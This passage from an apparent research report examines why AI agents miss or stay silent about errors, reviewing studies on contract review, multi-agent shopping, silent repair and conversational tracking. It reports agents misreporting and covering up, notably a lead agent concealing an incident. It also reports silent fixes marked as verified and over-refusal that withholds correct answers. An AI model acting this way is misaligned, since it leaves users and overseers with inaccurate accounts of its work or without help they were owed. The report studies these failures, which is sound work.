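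In one run, though, agents seem to have noticed something that was played down in the final report. Fukui's software collected private notes from Claude Opus 4.7 agents as they reviewed the contract. One agent noted that the contract looked mutual but favoured the same party throughout, which became clear only when the agent compared several sections. In the report, this appeared only as a remark that the contract was "a beautiful artifact, in a grim way". The report flagged none of the four planted contradictions.

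Fukui concludes that the agents saw the defect and didn't report it. But nothing in the quoted notes is about the conflict between the Singapore and Tokyo clauses, so the agents may have noticed that the contract was one-sided and missed the contradictions. The remark about a grim artifact is still a good example of an unmarked oddity, since a client could read it without learning that the contract was bad for them. Fukui couldn't measure how often this happens, because at most half of the cases an automated judge flagged were genuine.

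An agent can also state its objection clearly but to the wrong party. Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, recorded more than 2,500 runs in which agents worked with other agents, often on behalf of different people. In one, a shopping agent needed eight tents. The seller's agent claimed that only two were left and that more would take 18 days, but the seller's public shipping board listed a carton of the same tents. The shopping agent replied, "That does not add up," and asked for the stock figures. The seller had 40 tents, but its agent refused to disclose this, and the shopping agent closed the task without buying any.

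The researchers call this "detection without consequence", which is a little harsh on the shopper because it couldn't force the seller to sell. But the shopper could have told its user that the seller's story conflicted with the shipping board, so that the user could ring the shop. A record that gives only the outcome, "no purchase", would not show this omission.

In another run, an escrow agent, which holds a buyer's payment until delivery, noticed that the buyer and the seller had given different tracking numbers for a parcel. A refund depended on the parcel having gone to the wrong postcode. The agent accepted the seller's claim that the postcode was right, although the seller's own filed record listed a different postcode, and it held the $428 instead of refunding it.

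In a security exercise, an analyst agent worked out that the compromised machine was vpn-gw-2 and told the lead agent, which had isolated vpn-gw-1. The lead was covering up the incident and refused to change its target. The analyst's written account named the right machine, but its final record listed vpn-gw-1 in the field for the isolated machine. That may accurately record what the lead had done, but someone who read only that field could think the threat was over.

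An agent can also admit a gap but mislead the user about its cause. In a legal task, an agent's memo stated that a commitment letter was "not available for review". Another agent in its directory had the letter, but the first agent never asked for it. A client would probably conclude that nobody could obtain the letter. Shekkizhar and colleagues make claims only about which failures occur, so these cases don't show how common each failure is.

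### Fixing the problem without mentioning it

An agent may leave a problem unreported because it has already fixed it. The repair may be wrong, and the user won't know that there was one. SilentGuard tested a version of its software that recalculated a failed count by another route and passed on the result as verified. That version produced the right count in 57.3% of runs with the kinds of fault it was designed for. The researchers then wrote six new kinds of fault and ran the software on 216 tasks, without a language model.

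| What the software did | Right counts | Wrong counts | No count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on every count | 84 | 132 | 0 |
| Withheld counts that failed the check | 41 | 53 | 122 |
| Repaired counts that failed the check | 79 | 102 | 35 |

Repairing gave nearly twice as many right counts as withholding, but also nearly twice as many wrong ones. In 49 cases the software marked a wrong repair as verified, so a user couldn't have told it from a right one. A note that the count came from a recalculation would have kept the extra right counts and given the user a reason to check.

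Another way to fix an error without telling the user is to repeat the request. Software that sent every call twice completed 60.4% of tasks when the fault affected only the first call, compared with 47.6% for SilentGuard. It was almost useless against lasting faults, and it repeated a booking, payment or message 2.36 times per run on average. A user who isn't told may first learn of a repeated payment from a bank statement.

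Silent repair is therefore easiest to justify when the fix has no side effects, the user would clearly have chosen it, and the agent can confirm that it worked. Correcting a misspelt street name that matches only one address usually meets these conditions. So does replacing the beef lasagne with a vegetarian one, if the shop confirms the cancellation and charges only once. Buying the pink tumbler doesn't, because the agent had no evidence that the user would accept pink.

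Even then, telling the user in a sentence afterwards may be useful if the problem could recur. A user whose shop mixes up the two lasagnes every week might want to order elsewhere.

### The cost of too many reports

If an agent raises every doubt, the user ends up doing much of the work. *iPrefBench* measured this by adding a step in which two of the agents had to identify unclear details and ask about them before starting. The numbers of requests in the table are calculated from the paper's published percentages.

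| Agent | Necessary requests | Unnecessary requests | Tasks completed fully correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no added step | 29 | 19 | 39.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, with the step | 96 | 130 | 53.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, no added step | 24 | 10 | 26.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, with the step | 78 | 50 | 35.4% |

Both agents completed more tasks correctly, but they also made more unnecessary requests. Claude Sonnet 5 made 67 more necessary requests and 111 more unnecessary ones, while Qwen3.8-27B made 54 more necessary requests and only 40 more unnecessary ones. The benchmark counts a request as unnecessary if the agent could have worked out the answer from the user's history, though some users would still welcome such a question before a large payment.

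Suspicion can also make an agent withhold correct answers. When SilentGuard told the three GPT-5.6 models to run the consistency check themselves, wrong counts in faulty runs fell to 4.5%. But right counts in sound runs fell from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because the models mostly refused to answer.

Fukui found a milder version of this trade-off. From Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.7 with reasoning, the share of contradictions that teams missed fell from 94.4% to 73.8%, while false reports of contradictions in clean documents rose from 1.0% to 9.4%. Fukui attributes the change to stronger alignment training, but this is hard to establish because successive models differ in many other ways, and the last step in the series compares the same model with reasoning off and on.

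A question takes more of the user's time than a line in the final message. Suppose a question takes one minute and returning an unwanted tumbler takes 30 minutes. If the question would prevent the mistake, it is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 30. A line in the final message takes perhaps three seconds to read, so if the user can still cancel the order easily, the line is worth including when the chance is as low as about 1 in 600. An agent can therefore mention many more doubts in its final message than it should stop to ask about.

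Even short warnings lose their value if too many are unfounded. In the earlier example of a shop that gets one order in 100 wrong, only about one flag in 42 was justified. A user who has read 41 needless warnings may well skip the next one.

OpenAI says its GPT-6 Astra model balances these drawbacks by filling in routine gaps from context and asking when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If no reply comes, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for the user on consequential decisions.

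This is a sensible policy, but the agent has to know which decisions are consequential. One test comes from the Model Spec, which warns about actions that are difficult to reverse. An agent applying it would pause before tapping "Buy Now". Judging what matters to a particular person is harder. An agent that has found the right tumbler in the right size may treat the colour as a routine detail, although the user may have chosen that tumbler because it was cream.

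## What missed errors show about tracking a situation

An agent that orders a pink tumbler without comment may have lost track of the colour, or it may have decided that the colour didn't matter. Whether a missed error shows that the agent doesn't know what is going on depends on what tracking a situation involves and on how much we can infer from its silence.

### Tracking, recall and self-knowledge

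Situational tracking means keeping an account of the conversation and checking new events against it. For a single fact, let *v* be its current value in the conversation ("vegetarian") and *w* the value that a new event implies ("beef"). An agent tracks the fact if, without a reminder, it uses *v* whenever the fact matters and responds differently when *w* ≠ *v* than when *w* = *v*. Looking up the order again would count as a different response, even if the agent told no one about the mismatch.

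Under this definition, an agent can track the dish but lose track of the delivery time, so there may be no single answer to whether it tracks its situation. An agent also counts as tracking the current order if it works it out from the transcript at the right moment, even if it keeps no running summary internally.

Recall is less demanding, because a question names the fact to find and the model doesn't have to compare it with anything.

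In AI safety research, "situational awareness" usually means a model's knowledge of itself, including whether it knows that it is a language model or that someone is testing it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SAD* page describes the Situational Awareness Dataset, which tests this with 16 kinds of task. In one, the model has to say how many tokens a sentence contains, and in another it has to predict how it would have responded to an earlier prompt. A model could do well on both tasks and still accept a beef lasagne. A few lines of ordinary code could catch that mistake by comparing the two dishes, without any self-knowledge.

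### How people keep track together

People also have to keep track of a conversation, and they do much of this aloud. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) uses the term "common ground" for what two speakers believe they share. To add something to it, one person has to say it and the other has to give some evidence of having understood. The listener may have missed the utterance, noticed it without hearing the words, heard the words without understanding them, or understood it. Speakers aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", so they check more carefully when more depends on the details.

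Telephone numbers and addresses need careful checking. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the number back to the operator more than 70% of the time. In another call, a man gave his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the other speaker repeated "Forty-one", and the man corrected the last digit. An agent should check an order against its confirmation in the same way.

Clark and Brennan say that people also treat a fitting reply as evidence of understanding. "Your lasagne will arrive at seven" is a fitting reply to an order, so a user who reads it has reason to think the agent has the order right. But a language model can write that sentence without having compared anything.

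People who notice a mistake often let it pass. Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks (1977), in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation*, studied recordings of everyday talk and found that speakers usually correct themselves. Listeners tend to wait for the speaker to do so, sometimes leaving a short silence. When they do step in, they often only point to the problem. When one man called a waitress a "waiter", his friend said "Wait-er?" and he corrected himself. Listeners who offer a correction often soften it, for example by adding "I think", as in "Quail, I think."

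A listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it can also answer it, and Schegloff and colleagues found that people overwhelmingly answer without correcting. They give examples rather than counts, but their study does show that competent speakers stay silent about many errors, and an agent that commented on every slip would be tiresome. Many of the mistakes they describe are slips that leave the meaning clear, so the study doesn't suggest that a waiter would ignore the wrong dish.

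### From silence to a conclusion

The case against the silent agent has four steps:

1. An agent that tracked the situation would notice a wrong order.
2. An agent that noticed a wrong order would say so.
3. Agents often say nothing about wrong orders.
4. In those cases, therefore, they are not tracking the situation.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true, and earlier sections give plenty of evidence for the third premise. The first two premises are generalisations, and each has exceptions.

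Suppose a user asks a model to play a dinner guest who ordered vegetarian lasagne, receives beef and is too polite to complain. The model writes that the guest smiles, praises the sauce and moves the meat to the edge of the plate. Nobody in the story reports the mistake, but the model could hardly have written the scene without keeping track of it. This is an exception to the second premise, and a test that counted only complaints would score it as a miss. Researchers could avoid that scoring error by also counting indirect responses to the mismatch, such as moving the meat aside.

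A welcome substitution is another exception. Suppose the user has said that any vegetarian pasta would do, and the shop replaces the lasagne with spinach cannelloni at the same price. An agent that accepts the change without mentioning it may have compared the two dishes and correctly concluded that the user would be happy, so its silence is little evidence of whether it was tracking the situation.

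The first premise fails when a result is too ambiguous to call wrong. If the shop confirms a "classic lasagne", an agent that remembers the order may still not know whether there is a mismatch. Failing to check the menu might be careless, but that is different from forgetting what the user wanted. Test designers therefore need to decide beforehand what the user would accept and whether the context contains enough information to judge the result.

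People are a more surprising exception to the first premise. In an experiment on a university campus, a man with a map asked passers-by for directions. Two people carrying a door walked between them, and while the door hid him, the man swapped places with one of the carriers, who wore different clothes and had a different voice. Only 7 of 15 pedestrians noticed that they were talking to someone else. All seven were students of about the same age as the two men who swapped. When the men dressed as construction workers, only 4 of 12 students reported the change.

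The pedestrians who missed the swap kept giving directions, so they were tracking the conversation but not who they were talking to. The sample was small, but the result shows that a person can miss one change without losing track of everything. Missing the beef is harder to excuse in an agent, because the dish is central to its task, whereas a pedestrian giving directions has little reason to check a stranger's face. Choice blindness is similar but more complicated, because some people who reported no swap still justified their original choice.

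These exceptions weaken the argument without making silence worthless as evidence. Suppose an agent that tracks orders notices 90% of the wrong ones and reports 60% of those it notices. It then stays silent about 46% of wrong orders:

1 − (0.90 × 0.60) = 0.46

Suppose an agent that doesn't track orders stays silent about 95%. If the two kinds of agent are equally likely to begin with, one silence raises the probability that the agent isn't tracking from 50% to 67%:

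0.95 / (0.95 + 0.46) ≈ 0.67

If clear instructions raise the first agent's reporting rate from 60% to 95% and leave the second agent's unchanged, the same silence raises the probability to 87%. Silence is therefore stronger evidence when the agent has been clearly instructed to report errors. Repeating the test helps less than expected, because an agent that habitually keeps quiet will stay quiet each time.

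### Four explanations for a missed error

An agent may miss an error because it has no up-to-date account of the situation, or because it has one but doesn't check new results against it. It may also notice the mismatch but not report it, because it avoids contradicting people or because it needs more evidence or higher stakes before it speaks up. Small changes to a test should have different effects depending on which explanation is right.

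| Explanation | What should help most | What should make little difference |
|---|---|---|
| No maintained account | Repeating the order just before the confirmation | Permission to object |
| An account that the agent doesn't check | Having the agent list the ordered and confirmed dishes side by side | Permission to object |
| Reluctance to contradict | Permission to object, or attributing the mistake to someone who isn't in the conversation | Repeating the order |
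| A high threshold for speaking | Higher stakes, such as an order that nobody can cancel | Changing who made the mistake |

It is hard to tell from a recall question whether the agent lost track of the order or failed to make the comparison, since the question itself may remind the agent of the order. A better experiment would repeat the order in one version of the transcript and an irrelevant fact, such as the delivery address, in another. If only repeating the order helps, the agent had probably lost track of it. If repeating the order doesn't help but a side-by-side list does, the agent hadn't made the comparison. The list should be neutral, because telling the agent to look for differences would also encourage it to object.

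Clean controls would then show whether a change improved the agent's judgement or only made it flag more often. Suppose an agent flags 40 of 100 wrong orders and 10 of 100 right ones, which gives a sensitivity, *d′*, of 1.03. With permission to object, it flags 70 wrong orders and 31 right ones. Its *d′* barely changes, at 1.02, so it has only lowered its threshold for flagging. With a side-by-side list, it flags 70 wrong orders and 10 right ones. Its *d′* rises to 1.81, which suggests that the list led it to make a comparison it had been skipping.

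Permission to object would lead an agent to report more errors whether it had been silent out of reluctance or because its threshold for reporting was high. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could attribute the same mismatch to the user, the shop or the agent itself, keeping the evidence and the stakes equal. A reluctant agent should stay silent more often when reporting the mismatch means contradicting the user. However, the explanations overlap, because this pattern can also be described in signal detection theory as a threshold that rises when objecting is socially harder.

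No study described in this report runs all these comparisons, but some results narrow the possibilities. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, agents noticed about nine in ten failures that came with an error message, so they were not generally unwilling to report a tool's problems. Wrong values arrived early, at a median of the second step, when agents had relatively little text to lose track of. Two kinds of explicit failure arrived later, at a median of the fifth step, and agents noticed them as often as the early timeouts. Losing track of information is therefore unlikely to explain most of the missed wrong values. It seems more plausible that agents did not check their account of the situation, although some of the wrong values could not have been checked against anything, and reminding agents to check made almost no difference.

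Other results suggest that the problem lies in deciding whether to report an error. In the SilentGuard tests, a warning about a bad count had little effect until the agents were also allowed to give no number. In a yes-or-no test, a misplaced threshold between the two answers explained most of a very small model's errors.

*Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) supports the same pair of explanations, if its interpretation is right. In one example, a model calculated weekly milk production by multiplying the daily figure by 30 instead of 7, and reported full confidence in its answer. A probe of the model's internal states gave the solution an error score of 0.932, compared with 0.004 for a correct solution to another problem, given with equal confidence. The paper interprets this as a model that "knows it is wrong but does not say so".

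That reads too much into a probe, for the same reasons that apply to Goel and colleagues' arithmetic experiment. Probes trained on mathematics also worked less well on common-sense questions, which suggests that they were not detecting a general signal that something was wrong. The paper's subtitle calls the signal "diagnostic, not causal". Such a signal could still help a developer detect errors, but it is weak evidence that the model notices errors and doesn't report them.

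Whether an agent missed an error or noticed it and said nothing may not matter to someone relying on its output. Wu makes this point about people who rate chatbot replies, since a rater who notices a swap and says nothing supplies the same misleading label as one who misses it. But a developer choosing a fix needs to know which happened.

### Changing one word in a conversation

*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, AAAI 2026) tests the first part of tracking, the account itself. The study made small changes to short conversations and asked yes-or-no questions about them. In one conversation, a speaker asks whether Noah left oranges in the garage. The answer "he didn't" becomes "he did", which changes what a reader should believe about the garage. Other changes swapped two objects, altered a number, or replaced "all" with "some" or "and" with "or".

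The researchers wrote one set of 500 conversations by hand and generated another 2,114 partly with software. They tested ten models, most of them small and all now old. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on the handwritten set. Under "All versions", a model is counted as right only if it answered correctly about the original conversation and every altered version.

| Model | Original | Altered | All versions | When the answer was yes | When the answer was no |
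|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 79 | 74 | 49 | 66 | 86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74 | 72 | 49 | 55 | 95 |
| Phi-3-mini | 74 | 74 | 48 | 56 | 97 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 76 | 74 | 47 | 77 | 71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 71 | 71 | 43 | 53 | 94 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68 | 69 | 38 | 48 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 65 | 64 | 22 | 94 | 28 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 54 | 53 | 20 | 17 | 99 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49 | 58 | 19 | 57 | 55 |
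| Llama-3.2-1B | 49 | 49 | 14 | 11 | 96 |

Vashistha and colleagues conclude that the models' picture of a conversation is brittle. The low scores for all versions seem to support this, but most models did about as well on altered conversations as on the originals. The percentages imply about four altered versions for each original, so a model had to get roughly five answers right in a row. If it answered each correctly 75% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all five right only 24% of the time:

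0.75<sup>5</sup> ≈ 0.24

The best models scored 49%. Their low scores therefore reflect ordinary errors more than a particular difficulty with small changes. If models had overlooked the altered word, they should have done worse when it reversed the right answer. But DeepSeek's model, which favored one answer over the other the least among the better models, scored 75% when the change reversed the right answer and 74% when it didn't.

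Several models also leaned heavily towards one answer. Llama-3.2-3B was right 99% of the time when the correct answer was no, but only 17% of the time when it was yes. After training on the generated conversations, its score for all versions rose from 20% to 49%, and its accuracy when the correct answer was yes rose to 64%. Part of the gain probably came from correcting its bias towards "no", though the training may also have taught it to follow conversations better.

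In a separate test, the researchers stopped conversations at different points and asked models 364 questions about the people and objects mentioned so far. GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 86% correctly and Llama-3.1-8B 85%, while the two smallest models scored close to chance. The two higher scores are respectable for models of that generation, and they fit poorly with the researchers' claim that language models struggle to memorise crucial details.

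Each model saw one version of a conversation at a time, and that version contained no errors. The study therefore tests whether a model can work out a situation from what people say, but not whether it would check a shop's confirmation against what it had worked out.

### The same problem inside a dialogue

A model may also fail to make a comparison while serving a customer, even if it is able to make it. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue*, Kartáč, Lango and Dušek (2026) gave eight models the same travel problems in two forms, first as a single question with the relevant data, and then as the last message of a conversation in which the model played a travel assistant and had received the data as tool results. The 800 problems were of eight kinds, such as adding up ticket prices, finding restaurants open at a given time and choosing the shortest walk between sights.

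Most models scored between 0.87 and 0.97 out of 1 on the isolated problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored just over 0.70, partly because it often tried to write a program instead of answering. Scores fell substantially in the dialogues. The drop was larger for small models such as Qwen3 4B, but also significant for Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the strongest models tested.

In one example, a user wants the last train that reaches London before sunset, which the instructions give as 19:57. When asked this question on its own, the model correctly chose the 17:59 departure. In the dialogue, it put sunset at 9:20pm and recommended a train that arrives at 9:27pm. That sunset time contradicts the instructions, and the train arrives too late even by the model's own figure. Reluctance to contradict the user can't explain this, because the user had said nothing wrong.

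The researchers changed one feature at a time to find the cause. Spreading the isolated problem over several messages lowered scores, and merging the dialogue into one message raised them. Removing the tools often raised scores too. Instructions to act as a dialogue assistant lowered scores for about half of the models. The models also wrote much shorter answers in dialogue, even without instructions to be brief, and often gave an answer before justifying it. Some wrote that they lacked the tools for a problem they could solve in isolation.

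This is good evidence that a failure in conversation doesn't prove a model lacks the ability. The result may also overstate the problem for current assistants, since Kartáč and colleagues didn't test reasoning models, which they considered too slow and expensive for this kind of service. Telling the models to take more time over reasoning improved some models' scores, but it didn't make their answers longer, and most of the gap remained.

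### From a bare model to a deployed assistant

A deployed assistant is a model plus the software around it, so testing the model alone can understate or overstate how well the assistant tracks a situation. A shop's app might compare every confirmation with the order and block any mismatch, so the assistant as a whole would track the dish even if the model didn't. But the app might also require brief replies, add dozens of tools and shorten old messages, and a model that catches the beef when tested alone might then miss it.

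Software checks can be very reliable for the errors they cover. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tests one on agents that read datasheets, the documents that list an electronic component's properties. The researchers planted 50 failures in which the final value looked right but the agent had skipped a necessary step, such as consulting the document. Checking the final values caught none of these failures, while software that checked which tools the agent had used caught all 50.

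The perfect score was guaranteed, because each planted failure removed the kind of tool call that the software checked for. The software can't detect when an agent uses the right tools on the wrong document. In one run, Claude answered a question about one component's operating temperature by copying a row from the datasheet for a different component, a motor driver. Comparing the name on the datasheet with the name in the question, either by hand or with an automated rule, would have exposed the error.

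It is also hard to work out how many errors get past both the model and the software. Suppose the model misses 40% of wrong orders and the software misses 24%. If their misses are independent, both miss about 10%:

0.40 × 0.24 ≈ 0.10

The figure is zero if the software catches everything the model misses, but it could be as high as 24% if the software catches mainly errors the model would have caught anyway. Which is closer to the truth can't be determined from the miss rate of the model without the software.

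A miss in a bare-model test is still a reason for the developer not to rely on the model as the only check for that kind of error when the instructions and transcripts are similar. To estimate how often customers would receive the wrong dish without warning, testers would have to plant wrong confirmations in the complete app, with its usual instructions, memory and checks, and count the orders it blocks and the messages it sends.
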